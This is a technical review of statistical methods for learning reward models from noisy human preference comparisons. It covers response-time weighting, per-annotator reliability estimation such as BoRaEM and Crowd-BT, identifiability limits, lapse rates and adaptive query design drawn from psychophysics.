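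If the noise is symmetric, response times can also compare the gaps of different pairs. Suppose people pick A 75% of the time:

1. In the other 25% of cases, the perceived gap is below zero.
2. By symmetry, the perceived gap is more than twice the true gap in another 25% of cases. These make up a third of the answers for A.
3. Larger perceived gaps produce faster answers, so these are the fastest third. The time by which a third of the answers for A have arrived therefore depends only on the true gap.

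A shorter response time means a larger gap between the two options, even if the pairs differ in how noisy their answers are. But the learner needs many answers to each pair, and the relation between perceived gap and response time has to be the same throughout. Large preference datasets usually contain only one or a few answers per pair.

The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) needs only one answer from each anonymous annotator, but it assumes the drift-diffusion model. Suppose half the annotators have a gap of +3 and the other half −1, all with β = 1. The average gap is +1, but A wins only 61% of the choices, so a logistic learner infers a gap of 0.45. The method weights each choice by a function of its response time, so that the expected value of the weighted choices equals the average gap.

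This weighting requires knowing the boundary a. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, whose frequency depends mainly on the distance to the boundary and very little on the gap. Since β = 2a, the estimate also gives the noise level. In simulations and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, the method matched one that was given the boundary, while estimates from choices alone converged to a wrong value.

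The main method assumes that all annotators have the same boundary, and therefore the same β. Careless clicks could also mislead it, because very fast random answers look like evidence of a low boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and fixes everyone's boundary at ½, which sets β to 1. It uses response times to adapt to new annotators' rewards, and shows that this is not possible in general from choices alone.

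### Combining choices and times in a reward estimate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple consequence of the two drift-diffusion formulas. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

average choice / average time = Δ/a

The learner calculates this ratio for each pair and fits the reward weights by linear regression. The boundary a only rescales the weights, so it does not affect which option ranks first.

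The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets and then simulated new answers from the fitted models. When the total time for questions was limited, a learner that used response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices. The simulated answers followed the model that the learner assumed, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method performs when that model is wrong.

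Dividing by an estimated time has a weakness. If the learner overestimates the average time by 20%, it underestimates the gap by 17%. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this error with a corrected loss function. The learner first makes a rough estimate r₀ of the gap, for example from choices alone, and an estimate t̂ of the average time. With a = 1, it then finds the gap r that minimizes the average of

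(Y − (T − t̂)r₀ − r t̂)²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and T is the recorded time. With unlimited data for a pair whose true average time is t, the remaining error is

r − Δ = (Δ − r₀)(t − t̂)/t̂

The two initial errors multiply, so if t̂ is 20% too high and r₀ is 20% too low, the final estimate is only about 3% too low. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. It limits the harm from poor estimates of the average time, but the method still assumes that the drift-diffusion formula correctly relates choices and times to the gap. The method outperformed learning from choices alone on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including an image preference task.

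Reading time can break that relation. Suppose a = 1 and two pairs have gaps of 0.5 and 3. If the learner uses the ratio of average choice to average time, and each recorded time includes an extra 0.5 units of reading, the second gap appears 3.7 times as large as the first instead of six times. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, ignoring a constant delay made little difference. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the delay may depend on the text when the task involves language. Pairs of long responses could then appear closer in reward than they are, because they take longer to read.

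### Ranking strengths within groups

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and assumes only that within each group a faster answer tends to mean a larger gap between the two options. It needs no formula for response time. It trains the model to predict both the choices and the order of the gaps within each group, so differences between groups in speed or use of the rating scale have no effect. For a group with only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

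In simulations where each group had its own response speed, *ResponseRank* matched Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% as much data. A method that assumed a fixed formula for response times and ignored the differences in speed did worse than using no response times, so modeling an extra signal wrongly can be worse than leaving it out.

The researchers then tested several signals on MultiPref, a dataset of language model comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations per comparison. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models:

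- Agreement among the four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training, and matched its final accuracy with about 30% fewer comparisons.
- Stated strength, "slight" or "clear", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time performed poorly.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, assess several categories and justify their answers, all of which took time. They attribute the small gain from stated strength partly to noise in self-reports and partly to the uneven mix of "slight" and "clear" labels. Agreement between annotators worked best, but it requires several annotators per comparison, which is closer to repeating the question than to getting more information from a single answer.

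### How useful the signals are at near ties

The extra signals are least informative about the reward gap when the options are nearly tied. The table shows how much information one answer gives about the gap, relative to a plain choice at an exact tie. These values hold if the learner knows β and the relevant model is correct. The last column gives the upper limit for a scale with very many grades and known cut points.

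| βΔ | Choice only | Choice and response time | Choice with very fine grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 1.33 |

At an exact tie, response time adds no information about the gap, and even the finest grading scale adds at most a third. At βΔ = 3, response time more than triples the information, and fine grades increase it about sevenfold. A learner with these signals therefore has less reason to query near ties, where errors such as offsets do the most damage.

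Near ties also take longer to answer. In the drift-diffusion model, the average time falls as the gap widens, in the same proportion as the values in the "Choice and response time" column, so a minute of an annotator's time provides the same information at any gap. Li and colleagues tested a learner that used only choices and favoured predicted near ties. On the three datasets, it did worse than learners that did not favour near ties, partly because each one took up more of the available time.

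The learner can get information about β from near ties if it records more than plain choices, which split evenly at a tie whatever the annotator's β. With strength ratings and a cut point of 1, the careful annotator from the earlier example says "clearly" in 9% of answers at a tie and the hurried one in 76%. Response times also differ, since the average time at a tie is a². Estimating β from the ratings requires annotators to share a cut point, and estimating it from response times requires their evidence to fluctuate equally. The learner also has to rule out other reasons for a slow answer, such as a long text or two options that are hard to compare.

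Graded answers, confidence and response time do not remove an offset that annotators experience as a preference. If people find longer responses more convincing, they may choose them more often, rate them as clearly better, report more confidence and answer faster, so all the signals would support the same wrong reward.

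## Estimating noise and reward from the same answers

Most preference datasets contain no response times, and many contain no strength ratings. Without either, the learner has to estimate the annotators' noise from the same choices it uses to learn the reward. Those choices contain some information about both, because people tend to make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If an annotator never made mistakes, their choices would show only which option is better, not by how much.

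### What mistakes reveal

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky action has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. An annotator who never errs prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000. The learner therefore cannot tell from these preferences whether to take the risk, which earns more on average than the safe action only if the win is worth more than 10.

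Suppose the win is worth 5 and the annotator follows the logistic model with β = 0.2. They pick the win over the safe outcome 73% of the time, and the safe outcome over the loss 88% of the time. The log odds are 1 and 2, so the loss is twice as large as the win and the robot should refuse the gamble. The learner can work this out without knowing β, because β scales both log odds by the same factor.

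*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that comparisons with logistic noise reveal the relative sizes of reward gaps, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. It adds that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the relative sizes of the gaps either. For example, an annotator who reverses 10% of answers regardless of difficulty makes mistakes as often at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 0.1, so a logistic learner would infer that the two gaps are equal.

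In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulate a learner that chooses which annotator to ask. The annotators compare random pairs of restaurants, described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suit vegans. For each question, the learner picks from 21 annotators, with β values from 0 to 4, the one whose answer should most improve its estimate. Over 100 runs of 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most rational annotator. The learner began with high-β annotators, whose answers quickly establish which option is better, and then moved to lower-β ones, whose mistakes show how much better that option is.

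Once the learner has a rough estimate of the gap, the most informative β is inversely proportional to it. This β is about 2.4 for a gap of 1, as given earlier, so it is about 1.2 for a gap of 2 and 24 for a gap of 0.1. The last value is far above the β of any annotator in the simulation, so for near ties the learner should still ask the most careful annotators it has.

The simulated learner knew every β in advance, which Barnett and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Without that knowledge, a learner that sees a mistake rate of 27% can infer that the product βΔ is 1, but not β or Δ separately.

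### What separates β from the reward

Xing uses the Fisher information matrix for Δ and β to show that repeating a question does not help separate them. The matrix has diagonal entries β² and Δ² and off-diagonal entries βΔ, all multiplied by p(1 − p). Its determinant is proportional to β²Δ² − (βΔ)², which is zero, so the answers determine only the product βΔ.

Several annotators who share a reward provide more information than one. If one picks the better option of a pair 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, their log odds are 2 and 1, so the first annotator's β is twice the second's. The learner can still infer only this ratio, not either value of β.

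Annotators need not answer the same questions, but what they are asked must overlap. Earlier, a careful annotator answered all the questions about one feature and a hurried annotator answered those about another. Each annotator's answers determine β multiplied by the weight of the feature in question:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator (β = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Hurried annotator (β = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

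The two rows are multiples of each other, so any three cells determine the fourth. With only the top left and bottom right cells, the learner cannot separate differences between annotators from differences between features.

For a single annotator, a designer can fix the length of the weight vector and estimate β on the resulting scale. This avoids the distorted trade-offs that arise from fixing both. The designer can also use known rewards to set the scale, as in the calibration phase described earlier.

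Another way is to ask for absolute judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives every response its own noise level and proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these levels from the rewards. It also uses the probability that each response clears each of two fixed thresholds. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of clearing a threshold of 1, its average reward and standard deviation are both 1.

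### An algorithm for rewards and reliability

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a reward for each item and a β for each annotator from comparisons alone. Annotator s picks item i over item j with probability

P(i preferred) = σ(β_s(r_i − r_j))

A β of 0 describes a spammer who answers at random, and a negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse item. Fitting this model is hard because the unknowns multiply each other. The algorithm, BoRaEM, is a form of expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden variables and fitting the parameters:

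1. For each answer, let d be the estimated reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, and let u = β_s d. A mathematical identity based on the Pólya-Gamma distribution rewrites the logistic curve as an average of bell curves, each with a different value of a hidden variable. With that variable at its expected value κ, the log probability becomes the quadratic u/2 − κu²/2, plus a constant. Here κ = tanh(u/2)/(2u), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.12 when u = 4.
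2. Hold the rewards fixed and set each annotator's β to Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that person's answers.
3. Hold every β fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. The answers of someone with β near 0 hardly count, and a negative β turns a vote for an item into a vote against it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. Then shift the rewards so that their average is zero, scale them to a root-mean-square size of 1, and rescale every β to compensate. Return to step 1 until the fit stops improving.

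Suppose an annotator has answered ten questions, each with an estimated gap of 1, and picked the better item six times. BoRaEM starts every β at 0.8, so κ is 0.237 for each question and 2.37 in total. The sum of d is 6 − 4 = 2, and the new β is 2 / (2 × 2.37) = 0.42. A second update gives 0.41, which is almost exactly the log odds of a 60% choice rate. An annotator who picked the better item five times would get a β of 0 in the first update.

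The implementation also applies a Gaussian prior that pulls each β towards zero, by adding 1 to Σκd² in step 2. In the example, β then settles at 0.29 instead of 0.41. The prior protects against extreme estimates for people who have answered few questions, but it makes those people look less reliable than their answers suggest.

No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop short of the best overall solution. Shejole and colleagues prove that steps 2 and 3 end near the best solution for their round if all rewards lie within 0.1 of zero. Under that condition, even a fully reliable annotator with β = 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers only near ties, not the rewards of typical size 1 that the implementation uses.

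In a test on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces looked older, BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, BoRaEM scored 69.6% and Bradley–Terry scored 68.0%.

The advantage was much clearer when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some inverted their answers. As spammers rose to 44% of all annotators, the ordinary fit became much worse, while BoRaEM and two related methods held up best.

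Estimating each annotator's reliability, β, can make results worse when answers are scarce. In simulations where nobody answered maliciously, the ordinary fit did better with few answers because it didn't have to estimate these individual values. The smallest of these datasets had 2,000 answers from 500 annotators, or four each.

### Crowd-BT's mixture model

An older method, Crowd-BT, treats unreliability as a chance of reporting the wrong preference. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each annotator a quality η and use

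P(A preferred) = ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ)

An η of 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, ½ gives random answers and 0 gives reversed ones. When η is at least ½, the model is the lapse model with β fixed at 1 and a lapse rate of 2(1 − η) for each person. Near a tie, it matches BoRaEM's model with β = 2η − 1, but the two differ for easy questions.

| Reward gap | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | BoRaEM, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
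| 0.2 | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 91.7% |

Crowd-BT suits annotators who misread the instructions or click carelessly, and BoRaEM suits those who find small differences hard to judge. Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM on the reading passages (70.0%) and slightly worse on the faces (79.17%).

Both models also need an assumption about which annotators to believe. In BoRaEM's model, reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies the same kind of signed β, finds that the starting values of the reward determine whether the learner reaches the true ranking or its reverse. BoRaEM starts every β at a positive value, which amounts to assuming that most annotators prefer the better item.

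That assumption failed in the Crowd-BT experiments, where Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who reported the true preference only a third of the time on average. When every η started at 1, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one. When each η started at the annotator's accuracy on five questions with known answers, Crowd-BT ordered 90% of pairs correctly.

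### Averaging over β

BoRaEM produces one β for each person, and its prior only moves that number. A fully Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over β and averages the likelihood over it:

P(answers | w) = Σ P(answers | w, β) P(β), summed over the possible values of β

The table uses the earlier example of two candidate rewards with gaps of +0.5 and −0.5. It shows the probability of the first reward after ten answers, for three fixed values of β̂ and for a learner that initially considers all three values equally likely.

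| Answers for A | β̂ = 0.25 | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 4 | Averaged over β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 56% | 73% | 98% | 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 78% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Only six matching answers out of ten would be very unlikely from someone with β = 4, so the averaging learner lowers the probability of that value from 33% to 3%. Ten matching answers would instead raise it to 96%. The learner's reward estimates are cautious when answers conflict and confident when they agree, whereas estimates made with a low fixed β̂ are cautious in both cases.

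This works because the candidate rewards fix the size of the gap at 0.5. If the rewards can take any size, no number of answers will correct the prior on β. Suppose the prior gives β values of 0.5 and 2 equal probability and favours no scale for the rewards. Many answers can establish that βΔ is 2, but the gap Δ could still be 4 or 1. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, two hypotheses that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probabilities however many answers arrive. The posterior over the gap therefore stays wide, even if the answers settle which option is better. This doesn't affect the ranking of options, but it matters if the robot must weigh the reward against something measured in fixed units, such as seconds of delay.

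In Crowd-BT's Bayesian version, each annotator's quality has a Beta prior, a distribution over values between 0 and 1. For a single answer, averaging over the prior has the same effect as using its mean. If the prior is flat, the mean is ½ and the annotator's first answer doesn't change any reward estimates. The researchers often used a prior with a mean of 0.91, so they assumed that annotators were good until their answers suggested otherwise. After each answer, the method approximates the rewards and the annotator's quality as independent. This makes updates fast but discards the correlation between them, so it can understate the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which annotators are reliable.

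### What comparisons cannot determine

So far, each annotator has had a single β. Xing's model of limited attention allows a different β and a different offset for every pair, and Xing proves that the data then place no restriction on the reward. For any candidate reward and any choice of β values, setting each pair's offset to

b = observed log odds − βΔ

reproduces the choice rates exactly. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, and all these explanations fit:

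| Explanation | Gap | β | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to notice | +5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The responses are equally good, but A's format appeals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is worse, but its format appeals strongly | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Without offsets, the majority answer for each pair shows which option is better. But any reward that ranks every pair the same way still fits the answers, given a suitable β for each pair. The learner therefore learns only the order of the options, as it would from an annotator who never made mistakes. Xing concludes that more data or a larger reward model cannot help unless something restricts how β and the offsets vary.

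Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behavior. They prove the broader result that every possible reward fits the person's behavior when paired with some planner, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A learner that maximizes one of these rewards therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

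One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. They show that three useless explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.
- The person perfectly maximizes a reward that consists of doing whatever they do.
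- The person perfectly minimizes the opposite of that reward.

Any sensible explanation also has an alternative of about the same length that flips the signs of both the reward and the planner. BoRaEM's ambiguity between positive and negative β is a small example.

The argument depends on the programming language, since some artificial language could describe the correct explanation in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer than the useless explanations.

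They conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. The logistic model with one positive β is a strong assumption of this kind, which is why learners that use it can recover a reward at all. Data can sometimes refute it, for instance by revealing cyclic preferences, but cannot distinguish between two assumptions that predict the same answers.

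### When the noise model absorbs real preferences

A more flexible noise model can remove part of the reward. Suppose annotators' log odds of preferring an answer rise by 0.3 for every extra 100 words. A designer can assign this effect to an offset if they regard it as bias, or to the reward if they think people want more detail. If the model includes both terms, the comparisons determine only their sum, and the designer's penalties determine how much people appear to value detail. With equal quadratic penalties, each term gets 0.15. If the penalty on the reward term is twice as large, the reward gets 0.1 and the offset gets 0.2.

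FactorBT, one of the methods that Shejole and colleagues compare with BoRaEM, avoids this problem by having the designer list features that should not matter, such as screen position. This is reasonable for position, but the designer has to know which features are irrelevant.

Fitting a separate β for each annotator can treat a minority's preferences as errors. Suppose eight annotators prefer concise answers with a reward gap of 1, two prefer detailed ones with a gap of 1, and everyone has a true β of 1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices gives a gap of 0.57 in favour of concise answers, close to the average of 0.6. BoRaEM's model fits the data perfectly with a gap of 1 and a β of −1 for the two dissenters, so it counts their votes for detailed answers as votes for concise ones. Reversing consistently wrong answers is useful on the face data, where each person has a true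 age, but it misrepresents annotators whose tastes differ from the majority's.

### Why near ties make joint estimates unstable

When two options have equal reward, the annotator picks each half the time, whatever their β. Near a tie, the choice rate therefore hardly changes with β, and the learner needs a great many answers to estimate β. The table shows how many it needs for a standard error of 20% when the true β is 1 and the learner already knows the reward gap between the options.

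| Reward gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 430 |
| 1 | 130 |
| 2.4 | 57 |

Strength ratings do not remove the difficulty if the learner treats each rating as a fixed margin in reward. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons with a margin of zero provide no information about the noise scale.

BoRaEM's update shows the instability. If an annotator answers 20 questions with an estimated gap of 0.1 and picks the better item 12 times, step 2 without the prior estimates β at about 4. If they pick it 8 times, the estimate is about −4. An annotator with a true β of 1 would pick the better item 10.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so both results are quite likely, and the learner could mistake the same person for an expert or for someone deliberately picking the worse item.

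The Gaussian prior prevents these extremes but introduces a different error. It gives a β of 0.19 when the annotator picks the better option 12 times, and 0 when they pick it 10 times. A careful annotator who receives only hard questions therefore looks like a spammer, and step 3 largely ignores their answers. This is a particular risk for a system that follows the formula for the most informative β and sends near ties to its best annotators. To recognize these annotators as reliable, the learner must also ask them some questions with large gaps, even though it can already predict how a careful annotator would answer.

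## Asking questions that reveal the noise parameters

A learner can set aside some questions to measure the noise instead of relying on near ties to estimate β. The best reward gap for these questions depends on which part of the noise model is in doubt.

### Where the information lies

Suppose the learner knows the reward gap Δ of a question and wants to estimate β. A small increase in β changes the choice probability p at a rate of Δp(1 − p), and the answer varies by chance with variance p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

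information about β = Δ²p(1 − p)

An answer gives no information about β when the two options are tied. It also gives almost none when the gap Δ between them is very large, because the annotator then almost never makes a mistake, whatever their β. The information peaks at βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the annotator picks the better option 92% of the time. With β = 1, one answer at that gap provides 44 times as much information as one at a gap of 0.2.

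For the lapse rate λ, the same calculation gives

information about λ = (σ(βΔ) − ½)² / (P(1 − P))

where P is the choice probability including lapses. This keeps rising with the gap, because lapses account for nearly all the mistakes on very easy questions. As Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, point out, a single lapse looks like any other answer. Lapses are identifiable only because the choice curve levels off before it reaches 0% or 100%.

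An offset towards one side of the screen is easiest to detect when the two options are tied, because the information about it, p(1 − p), is highest there. The table gives the information from one answer about each parameter, as a share of the maximum for that parameter. All columns use β = 1, and the third also uses a lapse rate of 10%. Each column assumes the learner knows everything else.

| Reward gap | About β | About the lapse rate | About a position offset |
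|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 79% |
| 2.4 | 100% | 30% | 31% |
| 4 | 64% | 71% | 7% |
| 8 | 5% | 99% | 0.1% |

Even at the best gap, estimating a 10% lapse rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 76 very easy questions. Bak and Pillow used 100 answers in their simulations, and they note that lapse probabilities cannot be determined more finely than about 1% from that many answers.

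The questions must also be easy for the particular annotator. An annotator with β = 0.5 who never lapses still gets 12% of questions wrong at a gap of 4. A learner that attributed all of these mistakes to lapses would infer a lapse rate of 24%. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* does not treat mistakes on the easiest items as proof of lapses, since low sensitivity or too narrow a range of items can also cause them.

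### Finding the tie and β together

In practice, the learner rarely knows the gap exactly. In the earlier example, a robot had to learn how many seconds of delay, θ, a person will accept for a wider path. If the robot always asks about delays close to its estimate of θ, it learns θ but almost nothing about β. To measure β, it has to ask about delays that are clearly shorter or longer than θ.

The standard D-optimal design for a logistic curve with unknown location and slope divides the questions equally between two points, where the choice rates are about 18% and 82%. Here, those points are the delays 1.54/β seconds above and below the tie.

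| Choice rates at the two delays | Information about θ | Information about β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 18% and 82% | 58% | 79% |
| 8% and 92% | 31% | 100% |

The 18% and 82% points are a compromise between the best designs for estimating θ alone and β alone. But their positions depend on θ and β, which the learner is still estimating, so it has to revise the points as its estimates change.

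### How psychophysics handles the problem

Psychophysicists measure how strong a stimulus must be for a person to perceive it. The stimulus level at which the person reaches a chosen rate of correct answers is the threshold, and the slope of the curve corresponds to β. Early Bayesian methods such as QUEST and ZEST estimated only the threshold. In 1999, Kontsevich and Tyler published the psi method, which estimates the slope as well:

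1. The method assigns a probability to each combination of threshold and slope on a grid.
2. For every candidate stimulus, it calculates how uncertain it would be after each possible answer, measured by the entropy of those probabilities.
3. It presents the stimulus with the lowest expected entropy, updates on the answer and repeats.

This is information gain with β among the unknowns. The original method took the lapse rate as given, however, and the psychologist Nick Prins explains that a wrong value can bias both the threshold and the slope. Estimating the lapse rate afterwards from the same answers can make the bias worse, because the method never chose stimuli that would reveal lapses. The documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, includes a similar warning. But if the method also minimizes uncertainty about the lapse rate, it wastes many trials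 on a number that the experimenter doesn't need.

Prins's solution, psi-marginal, keeps the lapse rate in the posterior but averages over it before calculating the entropy, so the method presents very easy stimuli only when the answers would help to determine the threshold or slope. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* lets the experimenter choose whether to estimate, average over or fix each parameter. When Prins averaged over the slope as well, the simulated threshold estimates became more precise and the slope estimates became less precise.

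*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) also found that psi-marginal did well. In simulations of 60 to 120 trials, it and a variant with an adaptive grid estimated thresholds best. With 60 trials, they were about as precise as the original psi method with 120.

But averaging over parameters did not help when the curve had the wrong shape. People who judge depth from the difference between their two eyes' images fail when the difference is too small, and also when it is too large. For simulated observers like this, every method that assumed performance could only rise with the difference had a median bias above 4,000%. Allowing for a fall reduced the bias to below 5%. For observers whose performance never fell, the two best methods did no worse when they allowed for a fall, provided they had 120 trials. A reward learner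 could face the same problem if, for example, the much better of two answers is too technical for annotators to follow.

One finding from this field qualifies the advice to err towards a low β̂. ZEST assumes a fixed slope, which Chopin and colleagues set to 2 although the average measured in 71 people was 1. They report that the steeper slope reduced bias in the threshold estimate. A likely reason is that a steeper assumed curve lets a short series of answers move the estimate further from the prior.

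Watson's QUEST+ (2017) extends this approach to curves with any number of parameters. Montesano's *QUEST+ for the OPI* implements it for visual field tests, and also chooses each stimulus by entropy instead of placing it at the current estimate. According to *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions*, QUEST+ does not scale well beyond four dimensions. A grid with 20 values per parameter has 160,000 points for four parameters, but about 4 × 10¹⁵ for ten reward weights, β and a lapse rate. Reward learners therefore need random samples or a Gaussian approximation. Bak and Pillow use both for their own model with lapses.

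### Questions with known answers

Nobody can directly measure the reward gap between two texts the way psychophysicists measure the contrast of a pattern. To measure β on a fixed scale, a designer therefore has to create questions with known gaps, for instance by assigning the annotator a reward function, as in the calibration phase described earlier.

Often the designer knows which option is better but not by how much. If the answer is obvious, the designer can still use such questions to measure lapses, but not β, because that requires knowing the difference in reward between the options.

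An annotator's accuracy on test questions does not carry over to other questions unless the reward gaps are similar. With β = 1, the same person is right 92% of the time at a gap of 2.4 and 55% of the time at 0.2. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025), which deals with classification, assumes that each labeller's accuracy is known from past data and that the chance of a wrong label rises with the classifier's uncertainty about the item. The logistic model for comparison queries already makes errors more likely when the gap is smaller.

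### Repeated questions

If an annotator answers the same question twice, independently, and chooses a given option with probability p each time, the answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% at a tie, 61% at βΔ = 1 and 85% at βΔ = 2.4. Repeated questions cannot separate β from the gap Δ, but they can test the learner's prediction without relying on the features. If the learner predicts that the annotator will choose one option 92% of the time, repeated answers should agree about 85% of the time. If they agree only 61% of the time, the estimated gap or the noise model is wrong. But people may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

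Showing the pair again with the sides swapped can reveal a position offset. If L is the log odds of choosing A, then

b = ½(L when A is on the left − L when A is on the right)

A pair of identical options is useless for learning the reward but reveals the most about this offset. However, annotators may notice that the options are identical and answer differently from usual.

Repeating only suspicious answers can introduce a new bias. Ahadi and colleagues describe methods that send labels back to be redone if they look wrong. Suppose a learner expects A to win, the annotator picks A 73% of the time, and the learner replaces every answer of B with a second attempt. A then wins 93% of the time, so the learner infers a reward gap of 2.55 instead of 1. It can avoid this error by keeping both answers.

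### Triples

With three options, a learner can test the link function without knowing any of the gaps. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Under the logistic model, the log odds must therefore add up too:

L(A over C) = L(A over B) + L(B over C)

Suppose the reward gaps are 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C, and the annotator has β = 1 but answers at random 10% of the time. They prefer A to B and B to C 84% of the time each. Given those rates, the logistic model predicts that they prefer A to C 97% of the time, but the true rate is 93%. With about 250 answers to each of the three pairs, this discrepancy would be two standard errors. Detecting a probit annotator by the same test would take about 1,100 answers per pair if they pick the better option 88% of the time at a gap of 2.

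The test is useless when the gaps are small, because every link function follows almost the same straight line near a tie. A triple also cannot detect format or length bonuses, because they add up just as rewards do. If the logistic model fails the test, lapses are not the only possible cause, since pooling annotators with different values of β can also make A beat C less often than the model predicts.

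### Anchor judgements

The two-anchor result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* allows the learner to measure noise on a fixed scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal-curve values that correspond to a response's chances of clearing the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. The standard deviation s and average reward r are then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are "acceptable" (τ₁ = 0) and "excellent" (τ₂ = 1). The estimate of s is unstable if nearly everyone thinks the response clears both. With rates of 98% and 95%, s is 2.4, but lowering the second rate to 93% reduces it to 1.7. The thresholds should therefore lie on either side of the response's quality.

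The method improved reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. But the anchor labels came from other reward models and language model judges, so the results do not show how consistently people would apply such thresholds. Annotators may also disagree about what counts as acceptable, which would look like noise in the responses.

### Learning about the noise or only about the reward

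When the learner is uncertain about β as well as the reward, information gain can be defined in two ways. Joint information gain measures the reduction in uncertainty about the reward and β together. Reward-only information gain averages over β first, as psi-marginal does with its nuisance parameters. The difference between them is the information about β that the answer would provide if the learner already knew the reward.

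In the coffee robot example, suppose person-first and laptop-first are equally probable, and so are β values of 0.5 and 2. G and H are a new pair.

| Query | Gap if person-first | Gap if laptop-first | Joint gain (bits) | Reward-only gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G or H | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| E or F | +3 | +3 | 0.089 | 0 |

The joint rule chooses E and F, although both candidate rewards predict the same gap. The reward-only rule chooses G and H. If the designer needs only the reward, the joint rule wastes this question in the way Prins describes.

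A question about noise can still help the learner infer the reward after other answers have arrived. Suppose the annotator has preferred A to B, which raises the probability of person-first to 78%. If laptop-first is true, that answer was a mistake, so β is probably low. The learner then asks about E and F, and the annotator picks the worse option. This makes a low β much more likely, which weakens the first answer as evidence and lowers the probability of person-first to 66%. The reward-only rule accounts for this effect.

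But a rule that looks only one question ahead misses some of the benefit. Before the first answer, the reward-only rule scores E and F at zero, even though knowing β would help the learner interpret every later answer. Both rules also depend on the assumed model. If that model has no lapse term, neither rule will select questions to detect lapses, and Bak and Pillow warn that adaptive selection can fail in that situation.

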